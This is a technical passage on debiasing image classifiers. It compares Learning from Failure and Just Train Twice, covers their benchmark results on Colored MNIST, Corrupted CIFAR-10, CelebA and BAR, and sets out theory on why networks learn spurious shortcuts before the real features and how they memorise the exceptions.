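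Suppose the debiased model then learns the off-colour 7 and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The 7's weight rises to 0.978, because the biased model still gets it wrong. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that the rising weight isn't a problem, because it multiplies a falling loss. In this example, the weighted loss falls from 1.19 to 0.10.

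The printed formula leaves out parts of the method. For stability, Nam and colleagues replace each loss with a moving average of its past values, with a decay of 0.7. *EMO-Debias* (2025), which applies LfF to recognising emotions in speech, does the same. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) note in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* that LfF also divides each loss by the largest loss in its class. If the off-colour 7 had the largest loss among the 7s under both networks, this division would lower its weight from 0.741 to exactly 0.5, and the ordinary 7's from 0.019 to 0.007.

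Vandenhirtz and colleagues think these steps distort the weights. They propose using (1 − p)^q as the weight instead, where p comes from the biased model alone. In their two-classifier system, this raised accuracy on Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions from 64.2% to 71.6%, and results varied less between runs.

### Results on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10

Nam and colleagues first tested LfF on the two artificial datasets, where they could set the share of bias-aligned images. They trained a small network with three hidden layers on Colored MNIST for 100 epochs and a 20-layer image network on Corrupted CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on the balanced test sets, where a network that used only the shortcut would score about 10%.

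| Dataset | Bias-aligned training images | Ordinary training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
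| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

LfF beat ordinary training by 17 to 21 points on a second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, which uses mainly noise and blur. But it is still far from removing the problem, since the same networks reached 96.4% on Colored MNIST and 80.0% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 when trained on data without the spurious correlation.

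LfF surprisingly beats group DRO, even though group DRO uses the group labels. One possible reason is that most of the groups are tiny. Ten digits in ten colours make 100 groups, and when 99.5% of the images are bias-aligned, the remaining 300 or so are spread over 90 of those groups, with three or four images in each. The highest loss over such small groups is a poor guide for training. Group DRO also optimises for performance on the worst group, while this test measures average performance.

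The gains depend on the exceptions being rare. Vandenhirtz and colleagues reran LfF on Colored MNIST, generating a new dataset for each run. With 0.5% exceptions, LfF raised accuracy from 43.7% to 60.4%, and with 2%, from 73.3% to 77.0%. With 5%, it lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 81.2%, whereas Nam and colleagues had found a gain of almost eight points. With 20%, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 70.2%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect that with so many exceptions, colour is no longer easier to learn than the digit. LfF assumes the network learns the shortcut first. If the biased model learns the digits instead, the weights push the debiased model away from the right answer.

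### CelebA and Biased Action Recognition

On CelebA, Nam and colleagues used an 18-layer pretrained network and measured the unweighted average of accuracy over the four groups. For hair colour, LfF raised this average from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to group DRO's 85.4%. On the two bias-conflicting groups, blond men and non-blond women, the average rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. Because these are averages, accuracy could still be low on blond men if it was high on non-blond women. When the task was to detect heavy makeup, again with gender as the spurious attribute, the four-group average rose less, from 62.0% to 66.2%.

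Nam and colleagues also built a dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), as a realistic test in which nobody had labelled the spurious attribute. It covers six actions, each with a typical setting: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing on the surface of the water, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and vaulting against the sky. Crowdworkers answered yes-or-no questions about each photograph and drew a box around whatever showed the setting. The 1,941 photographs with the typical setting became the training set, and the 654 without it became the test set. LfF scored 63.0%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training and 59.7% for ReBias, a method designed for texture bias.

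This is problematic as evidence for LfF's mechanism. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) note in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that the BAR training set has no bias-conflicting images. Any that it does contain got in by mistake, so LfF can't have gained eleven points by finding them. Nam and colleagues say that LfF encourages training on relatively hard images, which may have been ones where the setting was less obvious.

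Lee and colleagues rebuilt the training set with 1,761 typical photographs and either 14 or 85 exceptions. LfF's gain over ordinary training disappeared, even though real exceptions should have helped it. It scored 70.2% with 14 exceptions and 83.0% with 85, against 70.6% and 82.5% for ordinary training. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports slightly lower figures for LfF on BAR with the same proportions of exceptions, 68.3% and 80.3%.

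### How biased does the biased model have to be?

Nam and colleagues tested how much the special loss matters by training the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy and keeping the rest of LfF unchanged. All these results are for training data that is 99% bias-aligned.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.3% | 22.7% | 20.7% |
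| LfF, biased model trained with cross-entropy | 49.9% | 25.2% | 22.9% |
| LfF, biased model trained with generalised cross-entropy | 74.0% | 41.4% | 41.3% |

The benefit disappears entirely on Colored MNIST and almost entirely on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The weight formula suggests why. If both networks learn in the same way, they have about the same loss on each image, so every weight is about one half. Halving every loss doesn't change the balance between images, so the debiased model is trained almost as usual.

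The learning curves in the same paper fit this account. An ordinarily trained network got all the bias-aligned digits right and about half of the bias-conflicting ones, so it had learned something about shape. The biased network also got the aligned digits right but was close to guessing on the conflicting ones. LfF depends on the difference between the two networks, and a network that is only somewhat biased doesn't provide it.

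Lee and colleagues found that generalised cross-entropy doesn't always provide it either. They measured the biased model's accuracy on test images at the end of training, on four datasets with about 1% exceptions. In one of these, Dogs & Cats, the spurious attribute is the animal's colour. Another, BFFHQ, is a set of faces to classify as young or old, where nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. On every dataset except Colored MNIST, the test images are all exceptions, so a model that used only the shortcut would score close to zero.

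| Dataset | Biased model | Ordinary training | LfF | Gain from LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 15.0% | 51.1% | 76.8% | 25.7 points |
| Dogs & Cats | 36.3% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 23.7 points |
| BFFHQ | 55.8% | 61.0% | 69.2% | 8.3 points |
| BAR (rebuilt) | 69.1% | 70.6% | 70.2% | −0.4 points |

LfF gains less the closer the biased model comes to an ordinary one. On the rebuilt BAR, the biased model does almost as well on the exceptions as the debiased model, which probably explains why LfF doesn't help there. There are only four datasets, and the last three columns are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy, but the pattern agrees with the ablation. Lee and colleagues also trained a biased model with explicit labels for the spurious attribute, and the debiased model did better than it does under standard LfF.

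The weighting rule matters too. Nam and colleagues kept the biased model but replaced the weights with a rule from RUBi, an earlier method that uses the biased model's prediction to mask the final model's output. On Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned images, accuracy was 52.4%, only two percentage points above ordinary training.

### LfF and a fixed error set

Suppose that in a two-label task, the first network gives the correct labels of two images probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. JTT's all-or-nothing selection upweights only the first image. If the debiased model gave both correct labels a probability of 0.6, LfF would weight the images 0.58 and 0.57. Soft weights avoid this arbitrary jump, but Nam and colleagues deliberately designed a rule with nothing to adjust, whereas JTT's user can choose λ_up to suit the dataset.

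Training both networks at once takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, which is less than JTT needs, but JTT produces an error set that people can inspect before the second run. Liu and colleagues argue that alternating between updates to two models generally destabilises training. Their experiment with recomputed error sets is only indirect evidence for this, because it took the errors from the final model and had no separate biased model.

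Timing is probably the more important difference. JTT's identification model has to be biased only when its errors are collected. LfF's biased model supplies weights throughout training, so it has to keep failing on the same images for 100 or 200 epochs. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) adopts generalised cross-entropy because an ordinarily trained model typically memorises the exceptions after a few epochs, and this loss makes the number of training steps matter less.

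The biased model in the ablation trained for the full length, so ordinary cross-entropy might still be useful for finding exceptions if training stops early. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest stopping after one or two epochs as a simpler baseline, which is close to what JTT does. Lee and colleagues trained five networks for only 1,000 steps each to pick out likely exceptions, then removed those images from the biased model's training data. With ordinary cross-entropy in these short runs, LfF reached 71.8% on Dogs & Cats and 70.9% on BFFHQ. With generalised cross-entropy it reached 81.5% and 75.1%, so deliberate biasing can help even when training is brief. Even without deliberate biasing, JTT did better than LfF on all four of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks. The two methods differ in their weights, timing and loss, so that comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

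## Why does a briefly trained model make mistakes on the right examples?

Just Train Twice does not explain why a briefly trained network gets the exceptions wrong. Learning from Failure had already given part of the answer. A correlation in the training data misleads a network only if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the label.

### Swapping the task and the shortcut

Learning from Failure trained networks on Colored MNIST to name either the digit, with colour as the spurious attribute, or the colour, with the digit as the spurious attribute. It did the same with the objects and types of image damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10. Swapping the target and the spurious attribute doesn't change the strength of their correlation, which held for 99% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on test images without the correlation.

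| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Accuracy after training with the correlation | Accuracy after training without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Damage | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on such a test set and benign if it doesn't. Colour is a malignant bias for a network learning digits, but the digit is benign for one learning colours.

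The same thing happens with medical images. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) took most of their pneumonia X-rays from one collection and most of their healthy ones from another. A network learning to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognize the source of the image. When the task was to name the source, the network showed almost no sign of using the patient's health.

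Their results also suggest that the strength of the correlation matters less than how easy the shortcut is to learn. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%. With about 10% exceptions, the pneumonia model's AUC was 96.5% on bias-aligned images and 31.2% on bias-conflicting ones. In a second dataset, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, the spurious attribute was gender, and about 11% of the images were exceptions. The AUCs there were 89.4% and 77.2%. The correlations were about equally strong, but the gap was 65 points for pneumonia and 12 for collapsed lung. The tasks and dataset sizes also differed, so the ease of the shortcut may not be the only reason.

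### Why the loss on the exceptions rises first

Final accuracy alone would not show that a bias is easier to learn, so Nam and colleagues also tracked the training loss. Under a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly dropped to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on bias-aligned images was near zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

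Nam and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding about wrong labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or random inputs, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. It concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. Once a network has learned to predict digits from colour, the labels of off-colour digits contradict its predictions as wrong labels would, so it should fit those digits late too.

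The 2017 paper also found that regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, can hinder memorisation without preventing a network from learning real data. This may be part of why Just Train Twice needs such a strong penalty on Waterbirds. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that separately trained networks can memorise the same random labels and still disagree substantially on new images, as one would expect of memorisation.

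The slow fall in the loss on exceptions is easy to understand, but the initial rise needs more explanation. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that it must happen under certain conditions. They consider two labels and assume a very wide network, whose training mathematicians can approximate with a linear model. Let ρ be the share of bias-aligned examples, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious feature and the core feature, the one that really determines the label. Their condition is

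$$\beta_s(2\rho-1)>\beta_c$$

If this condition holds, there is a period at the start of training when the expected loss is below log 2 on every bias-aligned example and above log 2 on every bias-conflicting one. A network that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of exactly log 2, about 0.69. An untrained network starts near this value, so its loss on the bias-conflicting examples has to rise before it can fall, as the network gives more probability to the wrong label.

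When 95% of examples are bias-aligned, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature misleads the network only if it is at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. When only 80% are, the correlation is weaker, so the spurious feature must be considerably easier to learn, at least 1.67 times as strong.

### A formula for the early scores

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* gives a more detailed theory that predicts how the network's output differs between groups. Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones. In this theory, each input is a sum of vectors, x = v_c + v_s + ξ, where v_c is the core feature (the bird), v_s is the spurious feature (the background) and ξ is random noise. The label c is +1 or −1, and the network predicts +1 when its output is positive.

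The network has two layers and starts from random parameters. If it is wide enough, it behaves at first almost like a linear model, whose output is the inner product of the input with a weight vector. Its early training steps are then simple to follow:

1. The outputs start at zero, so each step adds roughly the same vector to the weights, which is the average of label times input over the training set.
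2. The core feature v_c enters this average in proportion to how common its label is.
3. A background that appears with both labels partly cancels out, so v_s enters in proportion to the difference between its frequencies with the two labels.
4. To get a feature's effect on the output, take its inner product with the weights. The feature's length was already in the weights, so it now counts twice.

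Theorem 4.1 states the result. After t steps, the contributions of the two features are approximately

$$f_t(v_c)\approx c\,A\,t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad f_t(v_s)\approx c\,A\,t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here n_c is the number of examples with label c, n_{c,s} is the number that also have spurious feature s, and c′ is the other label. The constant A is the same for both features and depends on the learning rate, input dimension and activation function. The spurious feature dominates if its squared length times the frequency difference is much larger than the corresponding product for the core feature. This can happen even though the core feature is the better predictor.

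A corollary says that the groups become separable. Suppose that every majority group has at least K examples and every minority group at most k. For nearly all examples with label +1, the output satisfies

$$f_t(x)\ \ge\ A\,t\left(\frac{\|v_s\|^2(K-k)}{n}+\text{noise}\right)+b_t\quad\text{in the majority group}$$

$$f_t(x)\ \le\ A\,t\left(-\frac{\|v_s\|^2(K-k)}{n}+\text{noise}\right)+b_t\quad\text{in the minority group}$$

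where b_t is the same for every example with that label. The signs reverse for label −1. The gap between the groups grows with every step, and it is clear if K is much larger than k and the spurious feature is large compared with the noise.

These formulas cover only the first steps, while the weights grow steadily. Theorem 4.3 covers the point where the approximate linear model has converged, after a number of steps proportional to d log d/η, where d is the input dimension and η the learning rate. It uses the noise-to-signal ratio of a feature, R = σ/‖v‖, where σ measures how much the feature varies between examples. If the two labels are equally common and there are few enough exceptions, the core feature's contribution on majority examples is at most

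$$|f_T(v_c)|\ \le\ \sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c}+\text{small terms}$$

If the background's ratio is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. The proof compares the network with a model that uses only the background. That model fits every majority example apart from the noise, and relying on the noisier bird feature would only add error. Using the bird would help the model fit the exceptions, but there are too few of them to change the optimum much.

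### The formula applied to Waterbirds

The calculation below uses the Waterbirds counts to illustrate how the effect described in Theorem 4.1 could produce the error set of Just Train Twice. It is not a reported result. It assumes that the background feature's squared length is four times the bird feature's, a ratio that nobody has measured. It also leaves out the noise, the common factor A·t and the constant b_t.

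Land appears with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so its frequency difference is 3,442/4,795, or 0.718. Water appears with 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, so its difference is 873/4,795, or 0.182. The bird feature contributes 0.768 for landbirds and 0.232 for waterbirds, their shares of the training set. A positive total in the table means the network leans towards the right label.

| Group | From the bird | From the background | Score towards the right label | Enrichment in the JTT error set |
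|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.77 | +2.87 | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.23 | +0.73 | 1.0 | 2.40 |
| Landbird on water | 0.77 | −0.73 | 0.04 | 6.97 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.23 | −2.87 | −2.6 | 15.92 |

Groups with lower scores are more enriched in the error set that Liu and colleagues measured. The order of the groups is the same for any factor above about 1.5, so it doesn't depend much on the assumed factor of four.

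The example also explains why so many waterbirds on water end up in the error set. Their background agrees with their label, but water is a weaker cue than land because the dataset has fewer waterbirds. They score 1.0 instead of 3.6, so noise can more easily push their scores below zero. Just Train Twice attributes these mistakes to label imbalance, and the formula shows one way the imbalance could cause them.

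The identification model also missed most of the landbirds on water. The gap between the two backgrounds is 3.6 for both kinds of bird, so a method that compared each bird only with others of its class would separate the backgrounds equally well in both classes. *Identifying Spurious Biases* does this in its algorithm, SPARE. Just Train Twice instead puts the cut at zero for both classes. For waterbirds, zero falls between the two groups, but for landbirds it falls at the average score of the exceptions, so many of them land on the wrong side. The paper's measurements on CelebA fit this account: the groups that Just Train Twice found there mostly followed hair colour, which is the label, instead of gender.

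However, one of the omitted terms, b_t, could change the order. When the classes are unequal in size, b_t favours the more common label, so it would raise the landbirds' scores and lower the waterbirds'. If it exceeded about 0.46 in the table's units, landbirds on water would score higher than waterbirds on water. The match with the error set is therefore encouraging but can't confirm the theory.

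### Do the theorems apply to the networks people use?

The theorems assume squared loss, random initial parameters, and core features that are orthogonal to the spurious ones. The last assumption is plausible for Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto unrelated backgrounds. It is more doubtful for CelebA, because hair colour and gender both affect the same part of the picture.

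The theorems' assumption of random initialisation is the larger problem, because Liu and colleagues used pretrained networks on all four benchmarks. A pretrained network has already learned to detect many features, and how strongly it represents backgrounds and birds depends on its earlier training. The theorems don't specify those strengths.

In experiments, though, pretrained networks behave much as the theory predicts. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training* tested a network trained on Waterbirds by showing it only the bird or only the background from each picture. Early in training, the network's output was almost the same for the background alone as for the full picture, but very different for the bird alone. Fazla and Hashemi ran a similar test on pictures of landbirds on land and found that a ResNet-50's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the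 bird.

Pretraining may make the shortcut appear sooner. With pretrained networks, SPARE could separate the groups after one or two epochs. On a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch did not show visibly distinct groups until about epoch 8. It had learned to associate green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. The datasets differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

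Just Train Twice trains its identification model on Waterbirds for 60 epochs rather than one or two, but at a learning rate 100 times lower than the ERM baseline's. The time in Theorem 4.3 is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so by that scaling the 60 epochs are equivalent to 0.6 epochs at the baseline's rate. The strong parameter penalty complicates the comparison, but the identification model is probably still early in its training when it stops.

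### What makes a feature easy

In Theorem 4.1, an easy feature is one with a large squared length and a large frequency difference. Other researchers define simplicity differently, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the definitions in the literature are not equivalent. Some concern how rapidly a function changes with its input, and others concern how much it varies overall.

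It is useful to define simple patterns statistically. *Position* (2026) describes evidence that networks first learn how the class averages differ, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. But it cautions that networks may instead favour patterns that occur often in the training data, which also happen to be simple.

The swap experiment is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, because each digit and colour pairing has the same frequency in both directions. It does not rule out a subtler version. Nearly all the 3s in Colored MNIST share a colour, but people write the digit in many ways, so any particular stroke pattern is less common than the colour.

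The effect of a feature's size has been easier to test directly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to MNIST images and varied its brightness. The simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, helped when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature. The same bias led to worse results when the pixel was bright, which is consistent with the squared length in Theorem 4.1.

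That experiment also showed that the outcome depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the network learned both features at about the same time, so it did worse than with SGD when the pixel was faint and better when it was bright. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, another common optimiser, on artificial data with a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature. The SGD network relied heavily on the spurious feature, while the Adam network learned more of the core feature.

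This suggests using SGD for the identification model, which is supposed to rely on the shortcut, and a different optimizer for the final model. Liu and colleagues chose the optimizers by validation accuracy, and on both text datasets the best results came from SGD for the identification model and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the final one.

The amount of data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, which includes both a rule and corrections for the examples where the rule fails. A shortcut has a short description, but each exception lengthens the corrections, so with enough data a more complex rule makes the total description shorter. On partly artificial data, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

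As a rough example, a rule that is right on 95% of 4,795 images needs about 1,400 bits to correct its mistakes. With ten times as many images and the same share of exceptions, the corrections would take about 14,000 bits, so a much more complex rule that avoids them could give a shorter total description. Models should therefore be most likely to learn the shortcut on small datasets.

If an easier feature predicts every label, a network may never learn the harder one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image combined a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to get every label right, but the networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. Larger networks and stronger regularisation didn't help. The 2026 paper used a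 different method of searching for features and did find networks that use the vehicle, so a network can represent that feature even though ordinary training led to solutions that ignore it.

### Theory without the linear approximation

The theorems so far assume a nearly linear network, which might be why they predict a preference for simple features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids this approximation. Its inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR), so neither number is informative alone. The third number is the spurious feature, and it agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. Its average therefore differs between the classes, while the XOR rule appears only in how the first two numbers vary together.

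They follow a two-layer network through ordinary SGD training:

1. In a very short opening phase, the signs of the weights in the two layers line up, so that every neuron pushes the output in the direction of the spurious feature.
2. The weights on the spurious feature then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal grow at a similar rate but from a much smaller start. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost entirely from the third number.
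3. As the network becomes confident on the majority, the growth slows down. If exceptions are rare enough, the large spurious weights also suppress the XOR signal.

With high probability, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions as d grows. This happens even after as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that Just Train Twice must train its first network until the spurious feature dominates its predictions. Before then, the network's mistakes may not yet correspond to the examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. This could explain the poor results that Liu and colleagues got with too few epochs.

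The proof requires λ to shrink as d grows. In simulations with a larger fixed λ, the network did eventually learn XOR and classified both groups perfectly, though it kept the spurious feature in a separate set of neurons. For a simplified model with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when the signal catches up:

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

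Time τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and w_0 is the initial size of the signal weight. With w_0 = 0.01, the signal catches up at about τ = 18 if 5% of the examples are exceptions and τ = 59 if 1% are. Rarer exceptions should therefore leave a longer period in which the network's mistakes can be used to find them.

This calculation leaves out memorisation, because the network in this theory never sees the same example twice. It can stop misclassifying the exceptions only by learning the real rule. A network training on Waterbirds sees the same 56 waterbirds on land in every epoch, so it can also memorise them individually, possibly long before it learns to recognise the bird.

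## What happens to the error set if the identification model trains too long?

Once the identification model has memorised a picture of a waterbird on land, it labels that picture correctly, and Just Train Twice no longer selects it. As training continues, more of the 56 pictures drop out of the error set. The final model then trains on those pictures only once per epoch, as in ordinary training. This loss of bias-conflicting examples can be called depletion, though papers usually describe the identification model as overfitting or memorising them.

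Liu and colleagues stop the first training run after T epochs because an overfitted model could yield an "empty error set". The second run would then have no examples to upweight and would give the same result as ordinary training. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) argue that errors in the first stage of two-stage methods carry over to the second. Their example is overfitting in the first stage of Just Train Twice. Training accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it keeps rising as the error set empties.

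### Learned or memorised

An example can also leave the error set because the model has learned the real feature. The ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues classified all 56 training waterbirds on land correctly, but only 60% of new ones. If the training pictures are typical of the group, the networks would have got about 34 of the 56 right without training on them, and got the other 22 or so right only by memorising them. Just Train Twice has no way to separate the two kinds, since both are correct predictions on training images.

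Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) looked for memorisation on Waterbirds more directly in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. They scored each example by how much including it in the training set raises the probability the model gives to its label. Retraining a network without each picture in turn would take far too long, so they approximated the scores with TRAK. Under ERM, the two rare groups had higher scores than the common ones. Group DRO somewhat lowered the scores of waterbirds on land.

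On Colored MNIST, exceptions seem to leave the error set mostly because the model learns to recognise the digits. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) reports that with 5% bias-conflicting images, a classifier meant to be biased reached about 90% test accuracy after 10 epochs. Colour alone would give about 10% on a balanced test set, so this classifier had learned the digits. Training had to stop after one epoch for the classifier to be useful for finding exceptions. This is less worrying than memorisation, because the second stage is hardly necessary once a model has learned the digits.

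### Why the model keeps the shortcut

It might seem that a model which has to fit every exception would be forced to give up the shortcut. Bayat and colleagues show with a linear model why this doesn't happen. The label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1, and they agree in a share ρ of the training examples. On test data they agree half the time. Leaving out some random variation, each input has three parts:

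$$x=(y,\ \gamma a,\ \epsilon),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_\epsilon^2 I_d)$$

The core feature is y itself. The spurious feature is γ times larger, so the model learns it faster. The remaining d numbers are random noise that differs between examples, like the arrangement of leaves in a photograph. The model predicts the sign of w·x, and training minimises the average cross-entropy plus a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² on large weights.

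In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5, the model always learned the spurious feature first. Without noise, it then shifted its weight to the core feature, which was the only way to fit the exceptions, and it classified new examples correctly whether or not they were exceptions. With noise, it fitted each exception using that example's own noise, so the training loss went to zero without the shift.

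Theorem 2.2 describes the limit of a large dataset, with n → ∞, μ → 0, μ√n → ∞ and ρ > 0.501. The classifier then gets every training example right in both of these cases:

- If σ_ε → 0, it predicts y on new examples with probability approaching 1.
- If σ_ε stays above zero, d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ_ε√(d/m), where m = ρn is the number of bias-aligned training examples, it predicts a on new examples with probability approaching 1.

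In the noisy case, test accuracy is therefore 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones, despite perfect training accuracy. The condition on d makes the noise of different examples nearly orthogonal, so memorising one example doesn't affect the others. The condition on γ makes the spurious feature the fastest to learn.

The proof starts from the fact that the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs, in which example i has a coefficient α_i. The inner product of an example's noise with itself is about σ_ε²d, and with any other example's noise it is close to zero. Each training example's score towards its own label is then approximately

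$$y_i\,w\cdot x_i\approx\begin{cases}w_y+\gamma w_a+\sigma_\epsilon^2 d\,|\alpha_i| & \text{if it is bias-aligned}\\ w_y-\gamma w_a+\sigma_\epsilon^2 d\,|\alpha_i| & \text{if it is bias-conflicting}\end{cases}$$

The last term is the memorised part, and it vanishes on new examples. Without noise, it is also zero in training, so an exception can have a positive score only if w_y is larger than γw_a, meaning the core feature dominates. With noise, the last term can offset a spurious feature that points the wrong way.

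A rough calculation shows why training would lead to this solution. As the penalty shrinks, the model approaches the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. The calculation uses the Waterbirds counts of 4,555 bias-aligned and 240 bias-conflicting examples, with γ = 5, σ_ε = 1 and d = 3,000, and treats the noise of different examples as orthogonal. Using only the core feature requires weights with a squared length of 1. Combining it with the spurious feature and memorised noise reduces the minimum to 0.26, with w_y = 0.26 and γw_a = 0.74. A bias-conflicting training example then scores 0.26 − 0.74 + 1.47, or about 1, where the 1.47 comes from memorised noise. A new bias-conflicting example lacks that term, so it scores −0.47 and gets the wrong label. The combination needs smaller weights because the spurious feature is large and the model can spread the memorisation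 of 240 examples across many noise features.

In the same calculation, the model relies mainly on the core feature if d is below about 1,000. This suggests that the theorem's condition d ≫ log n is too weak. A linear model can use d noise features to fit only about 2d arbitrary labels, and the number of exceptions grows in proportion to n, so a d only somewhat larger than log n would be too small to fit them all. The mechanism probably needs d to be at least comparable to the number of exceptions. A large image network has enough capacity to tell 240 photographs apart, so this gap in the theorem matters little for the networks people use.

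### Stopping too early

An error set can also be useless because the identification model has learned too little. The table shows the Waterbirds error sets of some idealised models and the one Liu and colleagues obtained, reconstructed from their percentages. The last column gives the share of the second training set, with λ_up = 100, that a classifier using only the background would get right. The further this share falls below 95%, the less the final model gains from the usual link between bird and background.

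| Identification model | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Background alone is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 28 | 92 | 529 | 1,749 | 95% |
| Always answers "landbird" | 56 | 0 | 1,057 | 0 | 95% |
| Uses only the background | 56 | 184 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Just Train Twice, T = 60 | 49 | 69 | 136 | 4 | 61% |
| Fits every training image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |

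A model that guesses at random misclassifies about half of every group, so upweighting its mistakes doesn't change the groups' relative weights. A model that always predicts "landbird" misclassifies every waterbird on land, but these make up only 5% of its error set, so after upweighting, the background predicts the label as well as before. High recall for the worst group is therefore not enough. A model that uses only the background misclassifies exactly the images that should be upweighted, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Upweighting them by a factor of 100 reverses the correlation between background and label, while a factor of 19 would remove it.

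Even a slightly undertrained model adds many bias-aligned images to the error set. If it misclassifies 5% of the 4,555 bias-aligned images, it adds 228, nearly as many as all the exceptions together. *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) raises this as an objection to stopping after one or two epochs. At that point, the paper's models had not fully learned the shortcut and made a non-negligible share of errors on bias-aligned images.

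The mistakes become informative once the model has fitted a good part of the data. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) tracked the correlation between a model's mistakes and the true bias labels during training on a version of CIFAR-10. The correlation was around 0.6 when training accuracy reached 75%. With a quarter of the images misclassified, it can be that high only if at least about a tenth of the images are exceptions. If only 5% are exceptions, as in Waterbirds, the correlation can't exceed 0.40 at the same accuracy, even if the model misclassifies every exception.

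### How quickly the exceptions disappear

Hu and colleagues trained ordinary models for 30 epochs and measured the error rate on each group of training images after every epoch. One dataset was CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender and age as spurious attributes. The other was UrbanCars, with the type of car as the label and the background and another object in the picture as spurious attributes. Error rates fell in all groups on both datasets. On the bias-conflicting images in CelebA, the error rate was close to zero by the end.

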